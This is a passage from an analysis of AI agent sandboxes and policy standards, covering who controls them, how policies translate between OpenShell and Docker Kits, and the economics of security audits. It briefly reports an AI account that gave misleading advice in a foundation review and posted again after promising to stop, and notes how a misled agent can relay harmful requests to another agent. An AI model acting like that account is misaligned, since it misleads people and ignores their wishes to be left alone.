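Microsoft wrote in April that agent governance was "too important to be controlled by any single vendor" and that it hoped to move the Toolkit to a foundation. But in the project's governance file from that month, Microsoft reserved maintenance of the core packages for its own employees. Outsiders had to discuss a change to the core and get approval before they could submit it. The only active maintainer listed was Imran Siddique, who led the project.

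Siddique then applied to the Open Source Security Foundation, another part of the Linux Foundation. The discussion under imran-siddique's *Propose Agent Governance Toolkit for Sandbox stage* (2026) shows how useful an outside review can be. A reviewer called parts of the application misleading, including its description of its maintainers and its claim that software a few months old was "production-grade". Siddique withdrew the "production-grade" claim and corrected the list to three maintainers, all from Microsoft. A later version listed six maintainers from four organisations.

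The reviewer also noticed that Siddique had proposed the Toolkit to the Agentic AI Foundation, and said that only one foundation could have it. Siddique answered that he wanted to put it where it made most sense. The application was still open in May. Microsoft's documentation has since described the Specification as "AGT-owned source" (AGT is the Toolkit), so whoever controls the Toolkit also controls the Specification. IBM, KPMG and several security companies have endorsed the Specification, but endorsing it doesn't give them a vote.

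The Agent Control Standard has moved further from its founder. Its launch announcement on Business Wire said no single company owned or controlled it, though both coordinators it named worked for Zenity. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the Standard as a donation. OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws, and its AI project has more than 30,000 LinkedIn members. The donation shows that Zenity no longer owns the Standard, but the announcement included no voting rules or list of maintainers, so it doesn't show how an outsider could prevail in a dispute with Zenity's engineers.

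Version 1.0 of *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* lists Errico as its only author (Errico, 2026). Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone adapt the text with credit, and the Cloud Security Alliance invites people to join the working group. A security team that wanted a new requirement could probably get it considered more easily there than in the Toolkit's core, but would then have to persuade suppliers to build it.

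### Whom the agent is acting for

A check can confirm that an agent is allowed to issue refunds without establishing that anyone asked for a specific refund. Montenegro argues that people authorise goals while agents choose the actions, so there is often no record of who approved a particular action. A better hook would not supply that missing record.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an Open Project of the software standards consortium OASIS, is drafting a standard that addresses part of this problem. The Open Delegation and Identity Standard would link the person or organisation an agent represents, the authority the agent has received, and the particular instance of the agent that is acting (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026).

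GitHub currently can't tell a coding agent from the developer whose token it uses. With the three links in place, GitHub could see that a particular run of the agent was acting for her, with permission to open pull requests in one repository. If she had started ten copies of the agent and one misbehaved, GitHub could refuse that copy's requests without stopping the other nine.

The draft extends four technologies. OAuth lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing the password, and OpenID Connect confirms who has signed in. SPIFFE gives running software an identity it can prove cryptographically. SCIM helps organisations create, update and remove accounts across many services. Companies already use all four, so the coalition doesn't have to persuade them to replace their identity systems.

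Adoption will still require services such as GitHub to read the new information and act on it. At a working session in August, the coalition showed two early implementations and asked for comments on the draft. Anyone can contribute after signing a licence agreement, and sponsoring organisations also get a seat on the governing board.

The draft can't make a vague instruction precise. If the developer tells the agent to "improve the shop", a credential can prove that she gave the instruction, but a person still has to judge whether deleting an old payment page was an improvement.

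### What NIST and TC260 have published

The US government has so far encouraged companies to write agent standards instead of writing its own. In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, with plans to support industry-led standards, open source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

Early in the year, NIST also asked for public comments on threats to agents and on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. The paper on identity considered several technologies that the Coalition for Secure AI is building on, including OAuth and SPIFFE. These documents collected evidence and proposed work, but they didn't require any company to use a sandbox or adopt a policy format.

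China has a more centralised system, which includes TC260, its national cybersecurity standards committee. In September 2025 TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which gives general guidance on AI risks, including loss of human control. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards (GB) from recommended ones (GB/T).

TC260's security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654, took effect as a recommended standard in November 2025. A company that wants to offer such a service to the public must register it with the authorities, who assess its security, so the company has a strong reason to follow the standard. The requirements deal mainly with training data, models and how the service is run. They don't give security teams a common way to specify which files or tools an agent may use.

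### How a voluntary specification becomes binding

A customer can make a specification binding by putting it in a contract. NIST Special Publication 800-171, for example, recommends ways to protect sensitive government information on contractors' computers. NIST can't force a company to follow it, but the US Defense Department requires it in its contracts, and contractors pass the requirement on to their suppliers. Card companies do something similar without a government, through contracts in which shops that accept card payments agree to follow the industry's security standard, PCI DSS.

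Agent standards could spread in the same way. A hospital group might refuse to buy any agent product that didn't keep AARM receipts, and a bank might ask its software contractors to run coding agents behind one of the Agent Control formats. The contract would have to name the exact standard, because "ACS compliance" could mean Microsoft's Specification or OWASP's Standard, and the supplier could choose whichever was easier.

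A contract that named the Specification without a version would also let Microsoft change the supplier's obligations by editing the text. When Microsoft merged the Specification into the Toolkit, for example, it replaced the original method for redacting messages with the "transform" answer.

Governments can also write a standard into law, as many American states and cities do with the National Electrical Code. The European Union's AI Act keeps standards voluntary. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards, then decides whether to cite them in the Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must show that the method meets those requirements.

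The standards are late. The Commission first requested them in 2023 and originally wanted them finished by April 2025. In October 2025 a draft on quality management became the first to reach public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments. The following month the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that the rules would apply from December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most of these rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, a date Microsoft had cited in April as a reason to adopt its Toolkit.

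Even finished standards would cover only some agents. Whether the high-risk rules apply depends mainly on what a system is for, such as hiring staff or assessing creditworthiness. A coding agent that opens pull requests for an online shop would usually fall outside them, even if it could do a lot of damage with the wrong permissions.

### The argument for public control

Containment protects people who never chose to use the agent, which is one argument for public control. A small example comes from the Toolkit's own application to the Open Source Security Foundation, where an AI account joined the discussion and gave misleading advice about the foundation's process. When a reviewer told it to leave, it promised to stop posting, then posted again. The same account then apologized and said the agent would no longer take part there. The reviewers lost some time, and they had no say in the agent's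 permissions.

If an agent emailed thousands of strangers or attacked another company's server, its operator might bear only a small part of the harm, and so might spend too little on prevention. But sandboxes also protect the operator's own source code and passwords, which it already has good reason to guard. This argument therefore supports public rules for actions that affect outsiders much more strongly than it supports public control of, say, the calls that create and delete a sandbox.

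The next premise, that outsiders can't take part where companies write the standards, isn't quite true formally. Anybody can contribute to the Coalition for Secure AI's draft, and the OWASP project's members include researchers and government participants. In practice, somebody whose inbox an agent might one day fill is unlikely to follow a mailing list about delegation. Companies can pay employees to attend every meeting, and the coalition's sponsors get a governing vote that volunteers don't.

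A government agency has a duty to consider those people, but its consultations also tend to attract organisations that have staff to respond. It may also know less about the technology. Suppose regulators required a check on every change to an agent's memory. Gen's experience suggests that some platforms may not report such changes, so a supplier could be unable to comply. Engineers who work on the platforms would spot this quickly, but most of them work for the companies that the rule would bind.

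An agency could reduce this problem by specifying the required result and leaving the format to engineers. It might require that an agent get approval before sending bulk email to strangers, and that the operator record who approved it. Microsoft, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance could then offer different ways to comply. The public would have a say in what agents may do to them, and officials would not have to choose between terms such as "transform" and "modify".

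Supporters also argue that only governments can require compliance. Montenegro expects rival cloud platforms to try to keep control of their customers' agent policies, and he thinks only a regulatory mandate could overcome this. He credits compliance rules with the near-universal adoption of OAuth and SAML, an older standard for signing in. That seems doubtful for OAuth, which spread largely because websites and apps wanted to connect to accounts at companies such as Google and Facebook.

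Private companies can compel others too, as the payment card industry does. GitHub could refuse requests from agents that didn't identify themselves, and most developers would have to comply, but this would protect only GitHub. A careless operator who runs an agent on a rented server, with no large customer to satisfy, might never sign a contract that requires a sandbox. The law can bind that operator, at least within the country's borders, so the premise holds for the people most likely to ignore a voluntary standard.

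A serious objection to putting technical details in law is that the process is slow. The European standards have taken more than three years, while Microsoft changed its Specification's answers within months. A legislature can avoid some of the delay by passing a general duty and letting an agency update the list of acceptable standards. The duty would still need to be clear enough for operators to follow before the first standard was ready, or companies would face the uncertainty that led Europe to postpone its rules.

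National rules may also diverge. In a single task, a developer in Berlin might use an American model to change a database in Singapore. If one country required operators to keep the full text of every tool call and another limited how long they could store personal data, the operator might need different logs for different steps. Trade rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, but none of the three specifications for checking actions has that status yet. Until one does, governments could at least agree on a few outcomes, such as being able to identify the operator of an agent that causes harm abroad.

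## Interoperability and lock-in

If NVIDIA, Docker and Microsoft agreed on a single policy format, a security team would expect to write each policy once and use it in every product. It would also expect a separate benefit, the freedom to drop a supplier that raised its prices. The first benefit is interoperability, the ability of different products to use the same policy or interface with the same effect. The second is freedom from lock-in, in which the expense or effort of leaving a supplier keeps a customer there despite a better alternative.

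A shared format improves interoperability and reduces lock-in, but it doesn't fully solve either problem. Two products can accept the same file and enforce it differently. A customer whose files work everywhere can still be stuck with a supplier because of its hardware or its logs. A start-up with two short policies can switch suppliers in an afternoon even if nobody else supports its format.

### When two products accept the same file

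Dupuis writes that a Kit "means the same thing on any conforming runtime". To test that claim, let $E_A(p)$ be the set of actions that product A allows under policy p, and $E_B(p)$ the set that product B allows. The products interoperate on that policy if

$$E_A(p) = E_B(p)$$

Suppose a customer moves from platform A to platform B, and the two grant agents different permissions. If B allows less, an agent's job fails and somebody investigates. If B allows more, every job still works, so the customer can finish the move without noticing that its agents have gained access.

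The same rule can have different effects in different sandboxes, partly because they cover different parts of an agent. In OpenShell, a ban on a website applies to the whole agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox limits only shell commands and the processes they start, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The agent's file tools and MCP servers run outside that sandbox, so the same ban would not stop an MCP server from contacting the site.

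The same Kit can have different effects even in two of Docker's own products. Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* warns that a developer's local network rules and the employer's organisation policy do not carry over to a sandbox started in Docker's cloud. If the employer had banned a file-sharing site, someone would have to write the ban again for the cloud.

Docker's organisation policies show how a customer with portable files can still be locked in. The policies apply only to people with Docker's AI Governance licence. Administrators can use them to set different rules for different teams and to control which folders developers may share and which MCP servers they may use (the MCP rules are in another language, Cedar). The Kit contains none of these policies, so a customer could take every Kit to a rival and still have to rebuild its central controls. Logs can also make switching harder,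 because investigators who have built years of searches and alerts around one product's records would have to adapt them, even if the policy files were portable.

### One policy in two formats

For example, an agent might work on one GitHub repository, `acme/shop`, under a one-sentence policy that it may read this repository and open pull requests, may not delete repositories, and never sees the token. For simplicity, assume that the agent uses only GitHub's REST interface and that someone else has already uploaded the branch containing the fix. Uploading it would require another permission, which the policy doesn't mention.

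In OpenShell's format, the network part of the policy could look like this:

```yaml
network_policies:
  shop_pull_requests:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: {method: GET, path: "/repos/acme/shop"}
          - allow: {method: GET, path: "/repos/acme/shop/**"}
          - allow: {method: POST, path: "/repos/acme/shop/pulls"}
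        deny_rules:
          - {method: DELETE, path: "/repos/**"}
        credential_binding:
          provider: shop-github
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/gh
```

The two GET rules let the agent read the repository, and the POST rule lets it open a pull request. No allow rule covers DELETE now, but the deny rule would keep it blocked if a colleague later added a broader allow rule, because NVIDIA gives deny rules precedence.

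An operator stores the token outside the file under the name `shop-github` and attaches it to the sandbox, where the agent sees only a placeholder. The binding specifies where OpenShell may replace the placeholder with the real token. If the agent sends the placeholder anywhere else, OpenShell rejects the request, even if the network rules permit the connection.

Docker's Kit format can express nearly the same policy:

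```yaml
capabilities:
  - type: com.docker.sandbox/network-policy@2
    config:
      runtime:
        allow:
          - methods: [GET]
            paths: [/repos/acme/shop, /repos/acme/shop/**]
            hosts: [api.github.com]
          - methods: [POST]
            paths: [/repos/acme/shop/pulls]
            hosts: [api.github.com]
        deny:
          - methods: [DELETE]
            paths: [/repos/**]
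            hosts: [api.github.com]
  - type: com.docker.sandbox/credential@1
    config:
      phase: runtime
      service: github
      apiKey:
        proxyManaged: true
        name: GH_TOKEN
        inject:
          - header: Authorization
            format: "Bearer %s"
            domain: api.github.com
```

This follows the GitHub example that Bisi quotes from Docker, but assumes that allow rules accept paths too. Docker's example restricts paths only in its deny rule. The `proxyManaged` line keeps the real token on the host, and the lines under `inject` set where the proxy puts it in each request.

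| Part of the policy | In OpenShell | In a Docker Kit | What a translator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, method and path | Allow rules | Allow rules | Copy them, after checking how each product reads wildcards |
| Ban on deleting repositories | Deny rule | Deny rule | Copy it |
| Hidden token | A link to a credential that the operator attached | A request for a credential, with the header it belongs in | Rewrite it and set up the credential again |
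| Which program may connect | A list of programs | No equivalent | Drop it, which lets other programs connect |
| Whether to block or only log | The `enforcement` field | No equivalent in Docker's example | Make sure that "log only" doesn't become "block", or the reverse |
| The agent and its instructions | Outside the policy | In the same image as the requests | Package them separately |

A Docker Kit doesn't name any programs, so its exact equivalent in OpenShell is an empty list, which means "any program". A cautious translator would list only GitHub's command-line program. That is probably an improvement, but a script that used to give the agent access might stop working.

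Kits made for real use may be much less precise than this one. In Docker's *Build an agent workload*, the network request has the version label `@1` and lists only a website and a port. *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) uses the same version in a Kit for the Command Code agent. That Kit lets GitHub's command-line program reach two GitHub addresses and doesn't limit what it does there. The Kit hides the token from the agent, but the agent can still delete a repository if the token permits it.

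Hiding the token also depends on the runtime. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw, since fixed, through which a Kit that the developer had already approved could send the real key to an attacker after an update.

### Precedence and defaults

The two example files look alike, but an employer's central policy would affect them very differently. Docker's *Organization policies* explains that once an organisation policy is in force, allow rules in a Kit or on the developer's machine stop counting. Deny rules from every source still apply. If A stands for everything a set of allow rules covers and D for everything a set of deny rules covers, the agent may do

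$$A_{\text{org}} \setminus (D_{\text{org}} \cup D_{\text{local}} \cup D_{\text{kit}})$$

If the employer allows all connections to `api.github.com` because its developers need them, the Kit's narrow allow rules no longer limit anything. The agent still can't delete the repository, but it can now try to merge its own pull request with a PUT request, which the Kit's author never allowed. An author who wants a limit to still apply under an organisation policy has to write it as a deny rule.

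OpenShell works differently. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, a global policy applies in full to every sandbox, and OpenShell refuses changes to individual sandbox policies while it is in force. The agent may then do

$$A_{\text{global}} \setminus D_{\text{global}}$$

The ban on deletion would disappear unless the global policy repeated it. A team that tried to use the example file as the global policy would get an error, because OpenShell accepts the credential binding only in a policy for a single sandbox.

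Wildcards can also change meaning between formats. In OpenShell, a single star can match several parts of a path, while in many other formats it stops at the next slash. A rule that denies DELETE requests to `/repos/*/*` therefore blocks deleting both repositories and branches in OpenShell. In formats where the star stops at a slash, the same rule blocks deleting repositories but not branches, which have longer paths.

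Rule order can matter as well. The agent-control tool agentsh applies the first matching rule, according to its *Policy Reference*. If someone copied Docker's rules into it in their original order, with a broad allow rule above the ban on deletion, agentsh would never reach the ban.

Even ordinary words can mislead someone translating a policy from one product to another. OpenShell's "read-write" preset covers GET, HEAD, OPTIONS, POST, PUT and PATCH, but not DELETE. A translator who reasonably assumed that "write" included deleting would give the agent more access in the new product than it had in the old one.

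A conformance suite can catch some of these differences, such as how a product interprets a star, but it can't test the other rules on a customer's machines. Dupuis's claim is therefore plausible for what a Kit requests, though the access an agent gets depends on the host.

### What every runtime can enforce

The easiest common format to agree on would contain only rules that every runtime could enforce. If $F_i$ is the set of features that runtime i can enforce, that format is

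$$F_{\text{common}} = F_1 \cap F_2 \cap \dots \cap F_n$$

A common format that must work on every runtime can include only the rules they all support, so each new runtime leaves this set the same size or makes it smaller. Sprites, a hosted sandbox service, has network rules that allow or deny a domain, plus a way to include ready-made presets. If the common format had to work there, the policy for `acme/shop` would shrink to "may contact `api.github.com`" and would no longer distinguish between opening a pull request and deleting the repository.

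The other extreme is a format that includes every feature any runtime offers. For example, agentsh can redirect an operation to another target, or quarantine a deleted file so somebody can restore it. Few runtimes could enforce a policy that relied on those features, and a customer would have to check each runtime for support.

Most formats end up with a small core and optional extensions. Docker's Kits have this design, since adding a new type of request doesn't require changing the rest. But one type in Docker's tutorial, `com.docker.sandbox/sbx@1`, declares that Docker's tool may manage the agent's launch. Another company's runtime would have to imitate Docker's tool, ignore the declaration or refuse the Kit.

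Vendor-specific names can become standard in practice, as happened on the web. In the 2010s, browser makers added their own prefixes to experimental style rules, such as `-webkit-` for the engine behind Apple's and Google's browsers. So many websites used only the `-webkit-` names that Opera, and later Firefox, had to support their competitors' prefix.

If a runtime ignores an extension it doesn't recognise, the agent gets less access than its author wanted when the extension requests access, but more when it imposes a restriction. A common format could therefore let runtimes skip unknown requests but require them to reject a policy with an unknown restriction. OpenShell already does something similar across the systems it runs on. It can allow ordinary database connections under Docker and Podman, but elsewhere it rejects a policy that includes them until the underlying system can support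 the rule.

A standard could also define levels. The basic level might cover websites, the second methods and paths, and the third the program that opens the connection. Sprites could conform to the basic level without limiting OpenShell to it, and a customer could specify a level in a contract. Suppliers would still argue about which features belong in each level, especially if only one of them could meet the highest.

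Some limits don't need a common sandbox format because the service the agent uses can enforce them. For example, GitHub can issue a token that lets an agent read one repository's code and open pull requests but not delete the repository. That limit works in any sandbox, including Sprites. In October GitHub added narrower permissions for the apps that automate work on its service, as Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs*. When a service offers such controls, a customer can set part of its policy there and depend less on its sandbox supplier. The sandbox still has to control where else the agent can send what it has read.

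### What it costs to move

A simple model of the cost of changing supplier is

$$C = Nw(h_t + h_r) + H + NqL$$

N is the number of policies, w is the cost of an hour's work, and $h_t$ and $h_r$ are the hours needed to translate and retest each policy. H is the cost of new hardware. The last term is the risk of an error, where q is the chance that a mistake in one policy gets past the tests and L is the average loss if it does.

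In this made-up example, a customer has 60 policies and labor costs $100 an hour. Each policy takes three hours to translate and five to retest. Each also has a 2% chance of containing an undetected mistake, which costs $50,000 on average. The new product also needs $150,000 of hardware.

A shared format might cut translation to half an hour, which the customer would spend on a few vendor-specific fields, and might lower the chance of a mistake to 1.5%. If good shared tests also made the products interpret the format the same way, retesting might take two hours and the chance of a mistake might fall to 0.5%.

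| Cost | Separate formats | Shared format | Shared format and shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | $18,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Retesting | $30,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Expected loss from mistakes | $60,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| New hardware | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $258,000 | $228,000 | $180,000 |
| Total if no new hardware is needed | $108,000 | $78,000 | $30,000 |

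Now suppose the new product would save the customer $100,000 over its lifetime. If the customer can use its existing machines, the shared format makes switching worthwhile by cutting the cost from $108,000 to $78,000. If it needs new hardware, it stays with its current supplier in all three cases, so that supplier could fully support the open format and lose few customers.

The shared tests may also be worth more than the file format. In the model, the shared format alone saves $30,000, and the shared tests save another $48,000. Other assumptions would give a different result, but AI can take over translation more easily than the rest of the work. skills.sh's *generate sandbox policy* (2026) already gives agents instructions for turning a plain-language request into an OpenShell policy. Somebody still has to check that the new policy has the same effect as the old one. A prover like OpenShell's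 could help if somebody described both products' rules in the same logic.

Retesting can take a long time even for a standard setup. In *Getting Copilot to work in Docker Sandboxes*, DamirArh (2026) describes following Docker's instructions for running GitHub's Copilot agent in a sandbox and storing his token with the suggested command. Copilot then failed to authenticate, and finding and fixing the cause took "a non-trivial amount of time and effort". This is one person's experience and he wasn't changing suppliers, but a customer moving 60 policies could expect a few such problems.

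### Terraform and the right to fork

Supporters of open source answer worries about lock-in by saying that if a project's owner mistreats its users, anyone can take the code and continue it under another name. Terraform shows that this can work. It is HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and networks from text files that describe them, and many companies had written thousands of lines in its format.

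On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp announced that it would release future versions of Terraform under the Business Source License, which forbids using the software in products that compete with HashiCorp's own. HashiCorp could do this because outside contributors had signed an agreement that let it change the licence. Versions already released kept their open licence. Most customers could carry on as before, but companies that sold services based on Terraform could no longer rely on new versions.

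Several of those companies asked HashiCorp to reverse the decision. When it didn't, they forked the last open-source version. The Linux Foundation adopted the fork in September as OpenTofu, and its first stable release came out in January 2024, five months after HashiCorp's announcement. Existing files mostly worked without changes.

OpenTofu, the Terraform fork, had unusual advantages. Its founders' businesses depended on it, so they had a reason to pay engineers to work on it full time. HashiCorp also left an open licence on the plugins that connect Terraform to cloud services, without which OpenTofu would have been of little use. But OpenTofu needed more than the code. HashiCorp allowed its online plugin registry to be used only with Terraform, so OpenTofu had to build its own.

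The right to fork reduced lock-in by giving customers an alternative to HashiCorp, though it did not stop the company from changing the licence. The two products have since slowly diverged, which has made them somewhat less interoperable. In 2024, for example, OpenTofu added a way to encrypt the file that records what the tool has built. Terraform can't read the encrypted file, so a customer that turns the feature on has to decrypt the file before switching back.

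### Cumulus Linux

Cumulus Linux, by contrast, became less interoperable. It was an operating system for network switches, the machines that pass traffic between computers in a data centre. According to Controlplane Labs' *Open Source, Closed Rack*, it ran on 134 models of switch with 14 kinds of chip, including Broadcom's. NVIDIA bought its maker, Cumulus Networks, in 2020 and promised that the software would remain open. From version 4.4, released in 2021, it supported only NVIDIA's Spectrum chips.

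Users who already had Spectrum switches stayed, and others found alternatives rather than fork it. Controlplane Labs, which is highly critical of NVIDIA, contrasts this with VyOS, a fork of the Vyatta routing software. Volunteers started VyOS after the network company Brocade bought Vyatta and dropped the open edition, and they still maintain it thirteen years later. Controlplane Labs attributes the difference to ownership, since no hardware company controlled VyOS.

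Most of Cumulus Linux was open source, but switchd, the program that controlled the switch chip, was proprietary. To run on Broadcom's chips, Cumulus Linux also needed driver software that Broadcom licensed on its own terms. Users who copied the open parts would have had a version of Linux that couldn't operate their switches. The VyOS volunteers didn't have this problem because VyOS runs on ordinary computers.

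The same detail makes it harder to decide who was to blame, because NVIDIA needed Broadcom's cooperation to keep its promise, and the two compete in switch chips. For a customer with many Broadcom switches, the result was the same whichever company was at fault.

The open parts lasted better. FRRouting, a routing program that Cumulus engineers helped start, belongs to the Linux Foundation, and competing network systems still use it.

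### What a fork of an agent runtime would need

From these cases, a fork seems to need complete source code, the plugins or drivers that make the code useful, and hardware that the new developers can program. It also needs employers who will lose money if nobody maintains it. Such employers matter especially for an agent runtime, which soon becomes dangerous without patches.

OpenShell meets most of these conditions. Its code runs on ordinary machines and has an open licence, Apache. That licence also lets anyone build a closed product from the code, so NVIDIA could still keep its future improvements to itself, as HashiCorp did. But the CNCF has owned the project since November, so NVIDIA's closed version, not the open one, would presumably need a new name. Controlplane Labs had called for such a transfer.

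Docker's Kit specification is open, but `sbx`, the program that runs Kits, is proprietary and has no public source code, according to AI Engineering from Scratch's *Docker Sandboxes and Docker Agent 101*. A customer leaving Docker could keep its Kits but would need another company's runtime to enforce them. Until a conforming one exists, the right to fork the format is of little practical use to that customer.

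Sentry makes OpenShell's customers more dependent on NVIDIA, but only if they come to rely on it. A fork could copy OpenShell's supervisor and network rules, but not the BlueField-4 or the NVIDIA software that examines an agent's memory from outside the host. Developers could rebuild some of Sentry's traffic checks with Envoy, but the memory checks would need another chip with similar abilities and new software for it.

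How much this matters depends on how the customer writes its policies. If OpenShell's file contains every rule about websites, programs and folders, and Sentry only adds a second check, a customer that leaves NVIDIA's hardware loses a layer of protection but keeps a working policy. But if a rule allows a request only when Sentry has found the agent's memory intact, no other runtime can apply it as written. The customer would have to either delete the condition and accept more risk or stay with NVIDIA. Customers can partly avoid this choice by keeping such conditions in a separate file from the start, so they know what they would lose by leaving.

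## Who has a reason to look for security flaws

OpenShell's open licence lets anyone read its code but doesn't give them a reason to look for flaws. Checking a sandbox can take skilled people weeks, and every user benefits from what they find, including companies that paid nothing, so each company can reasonably hope that another will do the work. According to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics*, researchers began to realise around 2000 that many security failures came from wrong incentives, not technical errors.

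### Varian's model of shared reliability

The economist Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, treats reliability as a public good, something people benefit from whether or not they helped to pay for it. In his model, two companies depend on the same system. Company i gains $v_i$ if the system works, and each unit of effort costs it $c_i$. Its expected payoff is

$$P(F(x_1, x_2))\,v_i - c_i x_i$$

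Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two companies' efforts, F combines them, and P is the resulting probability that the system works. Each extra unit of effort raises P by less than the one before. Varian builds on work by Hirshleifer (1983) to compare three versions of F, which he illustrates with a city's defensive walls.

| Case | F | The wall | Who determines reliability if each company acts alone |
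|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $x_1 + x_2$ | One wall, as strong as the builders' combined work | The company with the most to gain per dollar of effort |
| Weakest link | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | One wall, as good as its lowest point | The company with the least to gain per dollar of effort |
| Best shot | $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | The company with the most to gain per dollar of effort |

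In the total-effort case, a company stops when another unit of effort costs more than it brings in, which happens at

$$v_i P'(x_1 + x_2) = c_i$$

The company with the higher ratio of benefit to cost wants more total effort than the other, so it does all the work. If the two companies acted together, they would count both benefits, and the company with the lower cost would continue until $(v_1 + v_2)P' = c_{\min}$. When they act separately, they always do too little. The company with the higher cost may also end up doing the work, since the one with the most to lose isn't necessarily the one that can find flaws most cheaply.

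Adding more companies doesn't solve this. Varian finds that if all the companies are identical, their total effort stays the same however many there are, even though the amount of effort worth making keeps growing. In the weakest-link case, no company gains by being more careful than the least careful one. If companies have different costs, each new company can only lower that minimum level of care or leave it unchanged.

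Finding flaws in a sandbox runtime depends mostly on total effort, because every hour of searching raises the chance of finding one, and each fix protects everyone who installs it. Writing the runtime is closer to a weakest-link case, because one carelessly written component can let an agent escape. Reviewing a policy format is a best-shot case, since one good reader can spot an ambiguous rule and get it corrected for everyone.

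Default rules can fit either of the last two cases. When a developer combines several of Docker's Kits, the Kits' allow rules add up, so the least careful author determines how far the agent can reach. Deny rules take precedence over allow rules, so one careful author is enough to block access.

### Fifty firms and one audit

Suppose 50 firms use the same runtime. An audit would cost $400,000 and remove a 5% chance that each firm loses $2 million. Each firm's expected gain is

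$$0.05 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$100{,}000$$

A firm that paid for the audit alone would lose $300,000. Together the 50 firms would gain $5 million from it, more than twelve times its cost. If five of them split the bill, each would pay $80,000 and still gain $20,000 overall. But each of the five would rather be among the other 45, who would each gain $100,000 without paying, so the group may never form.

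A dominant vendor can solve the problem if it bears enough of its customers' losses, for example through lost sales. The audit costs 8% of what the customers stand to lose, so the vendor will pay for it if it expects to bear more than 8% of those losses. NVIDIA, which sells hardware to run alongside OpenShell, might well bear that much. But the vendor still considers only its own share, so if it bears 10% of the losses, it will refuse a second $400,000 audit that would save customers $1 million, because it would gain only $100,000.

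With a foundation fund, each firm could pay $8,000 and gain $92,000. But firms can free-ride on voluntary dues just as they can on the audit, unless members also get something that non-members can't, such as a vote. A fund also has to cover the projects that need it, and Surtani notes that projects in the Agentic AI Foundation's entry phase get neither funding nor scanning for flaws. He also says that a project with one maintainer and sudden popularity is in "the highest-risk position in open source". Such a project could join the foundation and still have nobody checking its code.

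Liability makes someone pay for other people's losses. Varian shows that in the total-effort case, the right fine equals everyone else's losses and should fall on whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply. For a runtime, that is usually the vendor. A vendor facing an expected bill of $5 million would readily buy the audit, but a volunteer maintainer facing the same bill would probably stop publishing the software.

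If the vendor pays the victims instead of a fine, Varian expects many people to claim as much as they can after each failure. In the weakest-link case, this kind of strict liability also fails to produce the right amount of effort. A court instead has to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. For default rules, the court would have to decide how carefully a Kit's author must choose its permissions.

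Buyers can require a security audit without a new law. If a bank refuses to buy the runtime without one, and the bank's contract would bring the vendor $600,000 in profit, the vendor will pay for the audit. The other 49 firms benefit too. But the vendor may look for the cheapest audit that satisfies the contract, so the bank should specify what the auditors must examine and require the vendor to publish the results.

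### Heartbleed and the money that followed

OpenSSL is an open source library that many websites use to encrypt connections. In April 2014 its developers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and private keys. The faulty code had been public for about two years. One of the project's main developers had reviewed it before accepting it and missed the flaw.

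The model fits this history well. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and usually received about $2,000 a year in donations, though some of the world's richest companies depended on it. An engineer at Google, one of the companies with the most to lose, eventually found the flaw, and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently.

Within weeks the Linux Foundation set up a fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported an outside audit.

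The basic model doesn't explain why these companies paid, since each could still have left the others to pay. Heartbleed probably made the risk easier to see, and a public appeal made it embarrassing to refuse. If so, companies are most likely to fund projects that have already had a famous failure.

### The xz backdoor

xz Utils, a set of programs for compressing files, is part of most Linux systems. For years Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone, without pay. Starting in 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in early 2024, released versions containing a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker access to many Linux servers.

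Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions reached the stable releases of the major Linux distributions.

The backdoor worked through OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely. On some systems OpenSSH loaded xz's code indirectly, so users of those systems were exposed however careful OpenSSH's own developers were. That makes the attack a weakest-link case, but its discovery was closer to best shot, because one engineer's curiosity protected everybody. An audit of the public repository might have missed the backdoor, because part of it was only in the packaged releases.

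Varian's basic model assumes that every contributor's effort helps, but he also considers an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. The attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. Otherwise the defender has to make the greatest effort possible, and the attacker keeps attacking. xz's users together had a lot to protect, but its defender was a volunteer with little time, and the attacker could spend more than two years on the attack.

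This is a problem for foundations that measure a project's health partly by its number of outside contributors. Although new contributors can help with reviews, someone also has to vet them.

### What reviewers have found in agent sandboxes

After OpenShell launched in March 2026, the security company Trend Micro published a critique of its design. The company approves of the central decision to put the checks where the agent can't influence them. Its main criticism concerns messages between agents. Suppose one agent reads customers' complaints and asks another, through the Model Context Protocol, to issue refunds. If an attacker has misled the first agent, OpenShell can't detect it, because the request is still permitted traffic to an approved server.

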